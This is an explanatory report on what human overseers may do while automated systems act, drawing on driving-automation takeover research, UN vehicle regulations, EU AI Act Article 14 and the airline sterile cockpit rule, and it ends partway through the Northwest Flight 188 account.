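# What a human overseer may do while an AI system acts on its own

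## What an overseer does, and how much time there is to step in

An overseer is a person responsible for a machine that acts by itself, such as the driver of a car that steers on its own, a trader whose algorithm places orders, or a programmer whose software agent edits files. The machine does most of the work, which leaves the overseer with spare time, and rules in several fields limit how the overseer may use it. A side activity is anything an overseer does besides overseeing (driving researchers call it a non-driving-related task). Some side activities are harmless, but others make it harder to step in, and how much that matters depends on how much time the overseer has to do so.

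Two drivers on the same motorway, both in cars that steer, brake and accelerate on their own, can face different rules about where they must look. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which have to detect when they have reached their limits. Where national law permits it, a driver using one may watch a film on the car's own screen, and the film stops as soon as the car signals that the driver must take over. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver assistance systems, which leave it to the driver to notice when the system has reached its limits. A driver using one of these gets a warning after looking away from the road for more than a few seconds.

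### Watching, standing ready, reviewing

Words like "monitoring" and "oversight" cover three different duties, and a side activity that ruins one of them can be harmless under another.

An overseer who watches continuously has to spot trouble unaided, since there may be no signal. The time available to step in starts running when the event occurs, so every second the overseer then spends looking elsewhere leaves less time to act.

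Standing ready demands less of the overseer. They may do something else until the machine signals that it needs help, provided they stay awake, within reach of the controls and able to drop what they are doing. This works only if the machine detects every case in which it needs a person. Under UN Regulation 157, a system can be approved only if it recognises all situations in which it has to hand back control. If it misses one, a person who is only standing ready will probably miss it too.

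In a review after the system has run, the overseer reads the log, checks the changes and reverses the bad ones. What the overseer was doing during the run hardly matters. But review only helps with harm that someone can still undo, such as a deleted file that a programmer can restore from a backup the next morning, and not with harm like a collision.

### Levels 2, 3 and 4

For cars, the usual way to tell watching from standing ready is the scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. *J3016* (2018), from the engineering body SAE International, defines the levels by the roles of the user and the system. A car's level at any moment depends on which feature is running, so the same car can be at Level 2 in town and at Level 3 on the motorway. Permission to watch films therefore has to depend on the feature, and a driver who loses track of which one is on may follow the wrong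 rule.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to the role table in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the driver must immediately take over the entire driving task whenever the situation requires it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation* adds that this need may arise "with or without warning".

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) states that from Level 3 upwards the system performs the complete driving task while it is on. The person in the driver's seat of a Level 3 car becomes a "fallback-ready user", who stands ready to take over. CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains that a Level 3 handover is not immediate, so an inattentive driver has a little time to prepare. A Level 4 system never falls back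 on a driver, and while it runs, the person inside has no duty to watch or stand ready.

Levels 3 and 4 can be hard to tell apart because a Level 3 car may also be able to stop by itself. Assembly's *SAE Revises Levels of Vehicle Automation* lists "the possibility of some automated fallback" at Level 3 among the points that the 2021 edition clarified. Unlike a Level 4 design, a Level 3 design is allowed to count on a human response, even if it has a fallback for when the driver does not respond.

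*Driving Automation Definitions* gives the rule of thumb that anyone whom the system's makers expect to pay attention is still driving. British law similarly counts a vehicle as driving itself only if nobody is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored", as quoted in the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*. These tests separate Level 2 from Level 3 well enough, but they don't settle the harder question of what standing ready involves for a Level 3 user. In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, was still calling for a transparent and harmonised role for the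 "driver" or "fallback user".

### The condition an activity has to meet

The time budget is the time between the takeover request, meaning the signal that the person must resume control, and the moment harm occurs if nobody acts. Where no request is certain to come, as at Level 2, the budget runs from the critical event. A side activity is compatible with the overseer's duty if

*time to notice + time to put the activity down + time to understand the situation + time to act < time budget*

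and if this holds for nearly everyone who might be in the seat. Where it does not hold, the fallback has to cover the gap. The fallback is whatever the system does by itself when the person fails to respond, such as stopping the car.

Driving research divides the same interval into two parts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input on the wheel or the brake. This includes noticing the request, putting down any other task and at least some of the understanding. The rest of the time budget is the "takeover buffer", in which the driver brakes or changes lane. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), by the same three researchers, divides this buffer into a safety buffer, which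 lasts until the evasive manoeuvre is over, and a comfort buffer, which is the time left after that.

The buffer is the bigger part of the time budget. Liang and colleagues subtracted takeover times from the budgets that earlier studies had recommended and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, compared with an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. In their simulator experiment, 57 drivers had to steer around a collision ahead at 100 km/h, and buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results for safety and comfort. Part of that buffer is for comfort, so the bare minimum is lower. Still, a regulator who checks only how fast people take the wheel is checking less than half of the budget.

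At 130 km/h, the top speed under UN Regulation 157, a car travels 36 metres per second, or about 361 metres in a time budget of 10 seconds. Suppose there is a stationary obstacle at the end of that distance, and the car holds its speed and does nothing else to help. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², takes about 81 metres from that speed. Drivers may differ widely in how quickly they respond, even if they were watching the same film. A driver who makes the first input after 2.7 seconds, close to the average in the literature, has used 98 metres and has 263 left, which is ample. A driver who needs 8 seconds has only 72 metres left and hits the obstacle at roughly 44 km/h despite braking hard.

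The average takeover time is the wrong test because takeover times have a long tail. Liang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and they warn that time budgets based on means underestimate how long slower drivers need. In a fleet that issues ten thousand takeover requests a day, even a rule that works in 99 takeovers out of 100 would leave a hundred daily failures, and the fallback would have to handle every one.

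Giving drivers a longer time budget helps up to a point. But drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time, so a slow takeover in a test with a long budget does not prove that the driver needed all that time. A quick takeover under pressure also proves little, because drivers on short budgets overreact and control the vehicle poorly. The review finds that outcomes get worse once the budget is needlessly long, and drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it.

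A rule also cannot simply let the overseer judge how much time is needed. In the simulator study by Liang and colleagues, drivers worked on a memory task of varying difficulty until they were asked to take over, always 7 seconds before the collision point. The difficulty of the task affected how close they came to a collision and how they rated the risk, but their answers on how much more or less time they would have liked did not differ significantly. They seem to have judged the danger better than the time they needed.

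### What the fallback can cover

The 10 seconds in the arithmetic come from UN Regulation 157, where they refer to the start of an automatic stop, not to a crash. If the driver does not respond to the request, the car must wait at least 10 seconds from the start of the request before it begins to stop itself, unless there is a severe failure. It should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². At that limit, stopping from 130 km/h takes about 9 seconds and 163 metres.

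For an event the system knows about beforehand, such as the exit where the car will leave the motorway, the request must come early enough for the fallback to stop the car before it gets there if the driver is too absorbed in a film to respond. At full speed that means at least 19 seconds and about 524 metres of notice, unless the car slows down earlier, which the regulation allows. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or a load falling from a lorry, the system issues the request when it detects them, whatever distance is left. Until the driver takes over, it must keep driving and, if a collision is imminent, carry out an emergency manoeuvre.

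A fallback can create risks of its own. The UK government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* notes that a vehicle stopping in its lane is a risk to vehicles approaching from behind. So a rule that permits very absorbing activities and relies on the car to stop shifts some of the risk onto other people. The fallback may still be the better choice when time is short. One proposal in the UN's work on automated driving, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the system to go to its fallback without attempting a handover if there is too little time for one.

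### Five ways to write the rule

A rule-maker who accepts the condition must still write it as a rule that a driver or an employee can follow. The most familiar kind of rule lists banned activities, such as holding a phone, so anyone can check compliance at a glance. But new gadgets make the list outdated, and an activity missing from it may be just as absorbing. UN Regulation 171 relies on such lists indirectly, by requiring manufacturers to design the system to keep drivers from activities that aren't already allowed during manual driving.

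A list of permitted activities reverses the default, so anything not on the list is forbidden. Somebody can then check that each activity leaves the overseer enough time to step in before adding it. But harmless activities stay forbidden until somebody checks them, which may never happen.

A rule can also require the overseer to be "able to respond", without specifying activities. This is closest to the condition itself and the hardest to verify. UN Regulation 157 requires the driver to be "available" and judges this by signs a sensor can detect, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. Blinking doesn't establish that a driver is able to respond, since a driver in a furious argument on the phone also blinks.

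The best known measurable limit is how many seconds a driver may look away from the road. A camera can enforce this limit to the tenth of a second, but the limit covers only where the driver looks. According to the introduction to UN Regulation 171, current monitoring cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind has wandered.

The last option is to vary the rule by phase, making it strict when trouble is likely and loose when it is not. Airlines do this by phase of flight. Under UN Regulation 157, the phase changes when the car asks the driver to take over, and the car must then shut off any other activity on its built-in displays. This shortens the time the driver needs to put down the other task, at least when that task is on the car's own screen, but it doesn't affect a phone or a book. Phases also have to be predictable, and the rule does little for an emergency that happens during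 a quiet phase.

These forms combine. Regulation 157 alone uses a required state, measurable signs of it and a change of phase.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Outside transport, the law is much less specific. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of high-risk systems but uses none of the five forms. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply the system so that overseers can understand its capacities and limitations, monitor its operation and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

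The article covers all three duties. Monitoring is watching, the stop button presupposes someone ready to press it, and reversing an output is review. But the article does not separate these duties or tie any of them to a length of time. It does not specify how quickly the overseer must be able to reach the button, what else that person may do in the meantime, or what happens if nobody presses it. The requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system might rule out the worst arrangements, such as a stop button on a screen that nobody has open, but a regulator or a court would have to infer that from one general word.

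The article requires oversight measures to be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and a provider may identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out. These measures could easily include a limit on the overseer's side activities. The article already sets a specific requirement for people who check remote biometric identification. Two competent persons must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Road-safety officials have also considered side activities. CLEPA's *United Nations Automated Vehicles group adopts new road traffic rules* reports a UN resolution on when drivers may do other things while automation drives. The resolution covers the lead time of the takeover request and the monitoring of the driver's availability.

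Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union postponed it in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since July 2026. It is now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which according to The National Law Review include those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it is due to apply from 2 August 2028. The amended Act also provides for Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which could still set out how fast overseers must be able to act and what they may do while they wait.

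## Takeover experiments: how different activities slow a driver down

To use the time-budget condition, a rule-maker has to know how long people take to step in after reading, texting or dozing. Nearly all the evidence comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled the results of 129 studies, 116 of which appeared in 2015 or later.

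### What happens in an experiment

*Highly automated driving*, an experiment on the mental abilities that help people take over, follows the usual pattern. The experimenters seated each participant in a simulator and explained what a Level 3 car does. The participant then practised, which included driving manually for eight minutes through a suburb and along a motorway, and switching the automation on and off twice. In the main drive, the car held its speed and lane by itself, and the participant might have a text to read on a side screen. When the car met a situation it could not handle, it showed an alert on that screen and played an audio prompt. The participant then had eight seconds to take over by pressing a pedal, turning the steering wheel or pushing a button on it.

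Other experiments use different driving times, activities and warning times. In *Analyzing the Influencing Factors and Workload Variation of Takeover Behavior*, the car drove itself at 90 km/h for only two minutes before the takeover request. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* compares a leisure activity (watching videos and answering questions) with a work activity (reading news and sending messages). Its drivers had five seconds' warning. The hazard is often something in the car's lane. Zhang and colleagues describe a set of six experiments that all used two crashed cars as the hazard.

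Researchers may time the driver's first glance, when the eyes reach the road, when the hands reach the wheel, or the first deliberate control input. Many count an input once the wheel has turned by 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved by 10%. In the experiment with videos and messages, however, timing stopped when the driver pressed a "takeover" button, which a person can do before understanding anything about the road. Times from different studies may therefore not measure the same thing.

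How well people take over is harder to measure. Researchers often use the smallest time to collision during the manoeuvre and the hardest braking or swerving. Liang and colleagues found 38 such indicators in the literature and no agreed standard. The indicators can also conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly may keep a comfortable distance from the obstacle but handle the car badly.

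### What 129 studies found

Zhang and colleagues analysed their data in three ways. First, they compared two conditions within the same study, such as texting and no activity. This isolates a cause, but each comparison draws on only 4 to 17 studies. Second, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with all 520 average takeover times. This uses far more data, but the features often vary together, because universities tend to test students in simple simulators while companies tend to test middle-aged drivers in better ones. Third, they used a mixed-effects model, a regression that gives each study its own starting level. It uses all 520 averages and estimates the effect of one feature while holding the others constant.

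The 520 averages come from 4,556 participants and have a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. That standard deviation measures variation between the averages for different experimental conditions, so it understates how much individual drivers differ. Drivers who only had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average, near the bottom of the range, while those who got a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds, the longest average.

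The table gives the main effects on average takeover time. The model's figures are changes from a baseline of 2.15 seconds, which applies to a driver who had been looking at a fixed screen and was alerted by sound to an urgent situation with no other traffic.

| Feature | Difference within studies | Difference in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Activity on a handheld device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual activity, hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
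| More time available, or less urgency | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s | not in the model |
| Sound in the alert | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Vibration in the alert | −1.41 s | −0.35 s |
| Request the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | not in the model |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | not in the model |

A handheld device slows drivers under all three methods, but the estimated size of the effect differs. In the model, it lengthens a takeover by about 26% whatever the starting point, so it adds more seconds when the driver is already slow for another reason. In an earlier experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that moving the arms from the activity to the controls took longer than noticing and processing the alert. They conclude that drivers should not use handheld devices where takeovers can be urgent, and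 suggest a mounted display as the safer option.

Looking at something with free hands increases takeover time much less, by about 10% in the model. Listening and mentally demanding tasks had no significant effect on takeover time. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because these figures cover only the driver's first control input, not what the driver did next.

Urgency matters at least as much as the activity. Takeover times averaged 3.95 seconds at low urgency, 3.03 at medium urgency and 2.25 at high urgency. Zhang and colleagues explain that drivers may act more slowly than they can when they see no need to hurry. Drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seat first. If one study gives readers ten seconds to take over and another gives texters five, reading could easily look like the slower activity.

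Practice helps too. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that training would help more than many refinements to the alert. The choice of alert still matters in one respect, because a driver who is reading may miss a purely visual one. The within-study figures for sound and vibration are relative to a purely visual alert. These figures, and those for anticipation, traffic and closed eyes, rest on five studies or fewer.

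Age had no consistent effect, although some of the studies compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. Zhang and colleagues suspect that older drivers make up for slower reactions by being more cautious or less absorbed in the other activity.

### How a slower average lengthens the tail

Conditions with a longer average takeover time also had more spread between drivers, with a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation. This is probably the most useful number in the meta-analysis for a rule-maker, because it means an activity that slightly slows the average driver may slow the slowest drivers much more.

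Suppose that drivers with free hands need an average of 2.5 seconds to take over, with a standard deviation of 1 second, and that their times follow a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve that often fits response times. One driver in a hundred then needs more than 5.7 seconds. If a handheld device adds 1.33 seconds to the average and the standard deviation grows in proportion, that 5.7-second threshold rises by 3 seconds, to 8.7 seconds. If the standard deviation stayed at 1 second, the threshold would rise by only about 1 second.

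A time budget that leaves the average driver a second or two to spare could therefore be too short for thousands of real drivers, though the correlation can't be used to calculate how many. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their averages to set safe time budgets, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded.

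The slowest takeovers take even longer when the situation is not urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, had 26 drivers take over in non-urgent situations after either monitoring the system or reading. Claims Journal (2017) gives their ages as 20 to 52 and the simulated speed as 70 mph. Readers were slower, and their times varied more. According to Inverse's *It Takes 25 Seconds for Humans to Resume Control from Autonomous Cars*, takeovers took roughly 2 to 25 seconds without reading and roughly 3 to 21 seconds after it, so the headline figure is the slowest time in the study and comes from a driver who was not reading.

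None of these drivers had a reason to rush, so the 25 seconds doesn't show how long they needed. It is relevant to planned handovers, such as at a motorway exit, where drivers will often not have taken over within three or four seconds, even if the system assumes they will.

### Naming activities or naming their properties

Shi and Bengler (2022), in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance*, looked for the features that make one activity slow a driver more than another. They pooled only experiments on Level 3 systems and treated a takeover as a switch between two tasks. A driver listening to music can already see the traffic, and may have decided what to do, before the request comes, while a driver playing a game on a phone has to look at the traffic and decide what to do after it comes.

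Shi and Bengler report their results as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Drivers were slower to take over when they had to put something down first, with an effect of 0.625. They were also slower when the activity needed their eyes, with an effect of 0.326. The degree to which the activity's mental work differed from driving had an effect of just 0.096. Drivers doing any active task were slower than when simply monitoring, with an effect of 0.663.

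None of the pooled studies had set out to vary mental similarity, so Shi (2024), in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, tested it in a real car on a test track. Participants played Tetris, read a text and typed a summary, and watched a documentary, with a takeover after each. Drivers took over fastest after Tetris, which uses much of the same visual and spatial thinking as driving. They also tended to steer around an obstacle with more time to spare, although how hard they braked or swerved did not differ. How frivolous an activity looks may therefore be a poor guide for legislators deciding what to allow.

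This is a good reason for a rule to describe the properties of activities rather than name them. "Reading" covers both a hardback book on the lap and a page on the dashboard that vanishes when the driver has to take over. The two differ in whether the driver has to put something down, which is the property with the biggest effect. Shi and Bengler suggest running activities on built-in devices and giving drivers somewhere to put a book or a drink quickly, and a rule based on properties could reward both.

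The usual objection, that police officers can recognise a phone but not a property, is weak for the hands, since anyone who can see a phone in a hand can see that the hand is full. It is much stronger for mental similarity, which no officer or camera can observe, but the pooled effect is so small that a rule loses little by leaving it out. Named activities would still be useful as examples to show drivers how the rule applies.

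Judging activities by their properties also leaves two gaps. A sleeping driver has empty hands and no screen in front of them, so the rule has to require wakefulness separately. Shi also stresses that the approach can only rank activities against each other and can't show that any of them is safe. Whether reading on a fixed screen is acceptable still depends on how much time the particular system gives the driver to take over.

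Later evidence supports the importance of the hands. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a meta-analysis of 42 papers, sorts activities by whether they involve the eyes, ears, hands and mind. Activities that engage the eyes and mind lengthen takeover time, and those that also engage the hands lengthen it more. Most of the other factors examined had no significant effect across scenarios. That could mean the ranking holds fairly widely, or that the subgroups were too small to reveal exceptions.

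The literature is less settled on mental load. Liang and colleagues conclude that demanding mental tasks tend to slow takeovers, whereas Zhang and colleagues found no significant effect. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) cites experiments in which mental load delayed steering but not braking, which may explain the difference. Braking needs little thought, but a driver has to check that another lane is free before steering into it.

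The experiments that Liang and colleagues tabulate also show that the surroundings can matter more than the activity. In one experiment, a phone conversation added 0.18 seconds to the average takeover time of younger drivers in light traffic, while heavy traffic without a conversation added 0.94 seconds. In another, drivers watching a video took over 0.09 to 0.31 seconds faster than drivers on the phone with all seven kinds of alert, but the standard deviations were around 1 second, so those gaps are too small to base a rule on. Liang and colleagues count 23 influences on takeover time, and the studies they list suggest time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. They argue for budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation, which would require the car to predict, before it issues the request, how long the driver will take.

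### Fast is not the same as good

Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel before they understand what is happening on the road. Liang and colleagues cite studies in which the time people needed to get their hands and feet ready hardly changed between scenarios, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. The time needed to decide what to do varies much more. They also discuss a 2013 experiment in which drivers given 5 seconds to take over made their first input after 2.10 seconds, and drivers given 7 seconds made it after 2.89 seconds. The shorter limit was better if judged by speed alone, but even the drivers with 7 seconds had a poor grasp of the situation.

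Mental load, like a short time budget, can make drivers overreact, according to studies that Zhang and colleagues cite. Neither their meta-analysis nor Shi and Bengler's measured how well drivers took over, because many of the underlying experiments reported little except reaction times. The finding that listening and thinking hardly delay takeovers therefore does not show whether they make takeovers worse.

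*Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* describes an earlier experiment in which some people braked but could do nothing further to prevent a collision. It also cites researchers who found that drivers could almost never stabilise the car in certain situations, and who recommended that the car stop by itself in those situations without issuing a takeover request. One experiment in the review by Liang and colleagues tested how much time drivers need after their first input. Of four intervals from 3 to 6 seconds, 4 seconds was the shortest that kept the collision rate within the limit the researchers had set.

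This means rule-makers would learn little about whether an activity is acceptable by testing only whether drivers get their hands on the wheel within a set number of seconds. A better test would require drivers to make a real decision, such as how to respond to a blocked lane with traffic alongside, and count those who get through without hitting anything or forcing another driver to brake.

### Drivers woken from sleep

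The difference between how fast drivers take over and how well they then drive is clearest after sleep. People who have just woken go through sleep inertia, a period of grogginess and slow thinking. Wörle, Metz and Baumann (2021), in *Sleep inertia in automated driving*, used brain recordings to confirm that their drivers were in stable sleep before waking them. The drivers made errors in taking over and then drove worse by hand. According to *Resync* (2021), which sums up this line of research, sleep slowed reactions by about 3 seconds. It reports that 60 seconds should be enough for a takeover, but that people drove significantly worse with only 15 seconds.

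Tomzig, Wörle and colleagues (2025), in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, had 24 people nap in a simulator for up to 20, 40 or 60 minutes while the car drove. The seat reclined for the nap and rose again for the takeover, for which drivers had 30 seconds. The length of the nap made little difference, but the stage of sleep just before the alarm mattered. Drivers made more errors after waking from the deeper stages. But they were clearly slower to take over only after the lightest stage, so a study that measured only the time to the first input would have concluded that dozing was worse than deep sleep.

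After the drivers woke from deep sleep, their brain activity still partly resembled sleep, while their hearts beat faster, possibly from the stress of having to act at once. Participants had been told to sleep no more than four hours the night before, which made the takeover harder, but the road was straight and empty, which made it easier. Tomzig and colleagues advise against waking people from deep sleep to take control, and recommend giving them time to recover if they are woken anyway.

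A driver who has just woken from a nap may need minutes to take over. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) had nine people nap during 33 simulated drives and take over whenever they felt ready. They took 1.5 minutes on average and about 3.5 minutes at most. Aviation guidelines that Tomzig and colleagues cite recommend that pilots wait longer, 15 to 20 minutes after a nap, before returning to duty.

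A sleeping driver can't take over within the few seconds a Level 3 system allows, so Level 3 rules have to exclude sleep, but people may sleep anyway. Wörle and Metz, in *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, report that half the participants in a Level 3 simulator study fell asleep during it. In one of Shi's studies, 39 people experienced what they believed was a Level 3 car on a German motorway, and five of them then listed sleeping among the things they would do in one. Enforcing a ban on sleep will require some way to detect that the driver has fallen asleep.

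### The trouble with watching and doing nothing

Forbidding every side activity would make this particular problem worse. In *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, Flynn-Evans, Wong and colleagues (2021) tested 59 people on their normal sleep schedules of about six hours a night. Each did two simulated drives of about 48 minutes, one driving by hand and one supervising the automation with their hands on the wheel. The researchers counted slow rolling eye movements, a sign of drifting towards sleep. These averaged 14.5 while supervising and 5.0 while driving in the first of their three studies, and 6.9 and 0.8 in the second.

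After each drive, the participants took a five-minute reaction test. In the first two studies, they had more than twice as many lapses (responses slower than half a second) after supervising as after driving. Their average reactions also slowed, but only by hundredths of a second, which would make little difference in a takeover that lasts several seconds. The lapses and the drift towards sleep are more worrying.

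People in the third study listened to music of their choice during both drives. They still felt sleepier and had more slow eye movements when supervising, but they had no more lapses after supervising than after driving by hand. The other two studies had different participants, so the comparison is only suggestive. Also, none of the participants had to take over from the automation.

*Asleep at the automated wheel*, a simulator study with 60 drivers, tracked fatigue over an hour in twelve five-minute periods. It concludes that drivers of highly automated cars may need either fatigue monitoring or "controllable distraction" to stay alert and available. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a literature review, finds that voice assistants and scheduled periods of manual driving help people stay alert and resume steering sooner. Tomzig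 and colleagues relied on the same effect when they played a podcast to keep a comparison group of drivers awake.

However, the review of drowsiness also found that asking people to monitor the road improved their takeovers, partly by keeping them from becoming too absorbed in something else. In Shi and Bengler's results, too, people who were only monitoring took over faster than people who were doing another activity. But an experiment in which the request comes after a few minutes favors monitoring, because the driver has not yet had time to get bored. On a two-hour motorway drive, people doing another activity could well take over faster than those only monitoring, though nobody seems to have run an experiment long enough to find out.

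The activities that help most with boredom also do little to delay a takeover. Music, podcasts and conversation with a passenger leave the eyes on the road and the hands free, so a rule can allow them even for a driver who has to watch continuously. Reading on a built-in screen is harder to defend for that driver, because it takes their eyes off the road. For a driver who only has to be ready to take over, reading may be worth some delay because it helps them stay awake.

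### How far the results carry over to real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues used a real car. A simulator can make drivers look slower than they would be on the road, because they have less reason to hurry when nobody can get hurt. But other features of the experiments make drivers look too fast. Participants know that a request is coming, and in 92 of the studies they went through more than one condition, which matters because people speed up with practice. An owner whose car has driven itself without incident for three months isn't expecting a request and has had no recent practice at responding to one.

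The short drives matter for the same reason. According to the website Visual Expert, de Winter, Stanton and Eisma argued in 2021 that most tests end before drivers become tired, bored or complacent. The website also says that no research has tested really absorbing work, such as writing a complex paper. Many samples are also young because universities recruit their own students, but the study in *Tiredness and level 3 –automated driving*, from the German insurers' accident research body UDV, included drivers aged 18 to 87. Zhang and colleagues call for more research on people over 80.

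Drivers also take longer to take over when they have more warning. A review by Eriksson and Stanton, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found average takeover times of 1.14 seconds in studies that gave 3 seconds of warning, 2.05 seconds with 4 seconds, 2.69 seconds with 6 seconds and 3.04 seconds with 7 seconds. Ayoub and colleagues estimate that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, and note that the effect may disappear when the warning is very short. A manufacturer could therefore make an absorbing activity look harmless by testing it with little warning and reporting only the takeover times.

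Because there are errors in both directions, the ranking of activities is more trustworthy than the times in seconds. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest that simulators may get the direction of an effect right even when the numbers are off.

The available road data differ from the simulator data and from each other. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, which took 1.14 seconds on average, less than half the average in the meta-analysis. The drivers were probably test drivers who had been watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a commuter using a laptop would take over.

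Shi's test-track study is closer to ordinary use. Participants believed the car was driving itself, but a second driver hidden in the back was steering. The system worked at up to 60 km/h, and participants took over from it in a simulated traffic jam. Five of the 38 needed longer than the 10-second minimum in UN Regulation 157.

In 46% of the video recordings that Shi could evaluate, drivers behaved poorly during or after the takeover. Some moved the seat back into position or switched off the interior light when they were already driving, and some swerved around the obstacle without looking at the next lane. All the drivers had received individual instruction just before the drive, which is more than most buyers of such a car will get. Shi expects the same habits to do more harm at 130 km/h, where drivers have less time to correct a mistake.

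## Airline cockpits: rules that change with the phase of flight

For decades, airline pilots have supervised autopilots under written rules about what else they may do at the same time. The best known is the US "sterile cockpit" rule, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted in 1981. It restricts pilots tightly near the ground and only loosely in cruise.

### What the sterile cockpit rule bans

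The Code of Federal Regulations sets out the rule in *Flight crewmember duties* (14 CFR 121.542). During a critical phase of flight, an airline may not give its pilots any duty that safe operation doesn't require, such as ordering galley supplies, pointing out sights to passengers or filling in payroll forms. In these phases, pilots may not do, and the captain may not permit, anything that could distract any of the flight crew, such as eating meals, having nonessential conversations or reading anything unrelated to the flight.

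Critical phases are taxi, takeoff, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet, except cruise. An aircraft cruising at 8,000 feet is therefore not in a critical phase.

Some airlines and pilots complained that a ban on anything distracting was too open-ended, and they wanted each airline to write its own list for approval. The FAA refused in *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers Not Required* (1981), but it gave examples of what it would and would not allow. The ban covers talk about politics or the passing scenery. A flight attendant may enter the cockpit to report a serious illness, but not a broken coffee maker.

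The 10,000-foot limit was a compromise. The first draft treated every phase of flight except cruise as critical, and operators of short flights objected that some of their flights hardly have a cruise phase. Another commenter argued that conversation keeps pilots alert. The FAA saw "considerable merit" in this argument and relaxed the draft partly because of it, so it was already weighing distraction against the drowsiness of watching and doing nothing. The FAA gave no calculation of how much time pilots have to react above or below 10,000 feet.

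### The accidents behind it

Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 crashed on its approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, in September 1974, killing 72 of the 82 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, had the cockpit voice recording. According to its *Aircraft Accident Report* (1975), the pilots chatted about unrelated subjects until about two and a half minutes before impact. They then spent 35 seconds discussing whether a tower they could see belonged to an amusement park. During that time, the aircraft sank below 1,800 feet, the altitude it should have kept until the final approach point.

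An alarm sounded when the aircraft was 1,000 feet above the ground, and one of the pilots silenced it. They had 77 seconds to respond before the crash, far more than most drivers get in a takeover experiment, but they kept descending. The NTSB suspected that many pilots had come to treat this alarm as a nuisance. The first officer was flying by hand, so the crash is evidence about distraction in general, not about supervising an autopilot.

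The FAA's other main example is weaker, because the NTSB had found that the crew's conversation "was not causal". In that case, the crew of a PSA airliner chatted before colliding with another aircraft near San Diego in 1978. The FAA also counted 475 incident reports from 1976 to 1980 in which distraction had led to an error. It sorted them under headings such as altitude alerts (209) and equipment malfunctions (91), but gave no figure for conversation. Crews file such reports voluntarily, so the total doesn't show how often chatting leads to an error.

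The rule also does not cover distraction by necessary work. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Lockheed L-1011 near Miami became preoccupied with a suspected fault in the nose landing gear. The plane crashed, killing 101 people, and the NTSB attributed the crash to the crew's failure to monitor the flight. A sterile cockpit rule would not have stopped them from working on the fault, because safe operation required that work.

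### Northwest Flight 188

On 21 October 2009, a Northwest Airlines Airbus A320 with 144 passengers flew past its destination, Minneapolis, at 37,000 feet. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the incident to a missed radio change about two hours into the flight. A controller told the crew to switch to a new frequency, and the first officer read it back correctly but never switched. The captain was probably on a restroom break, so no second pilot was there to notice.

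After dinner, the pilots began discussing a confusing new system, brought in with Northwest's merger with Delta, for requesting their monthly schedules. The captain took out his laptop to show the first officer his results. A few minutes later, the first officer opened his own and began teaching the captain how the system worked.

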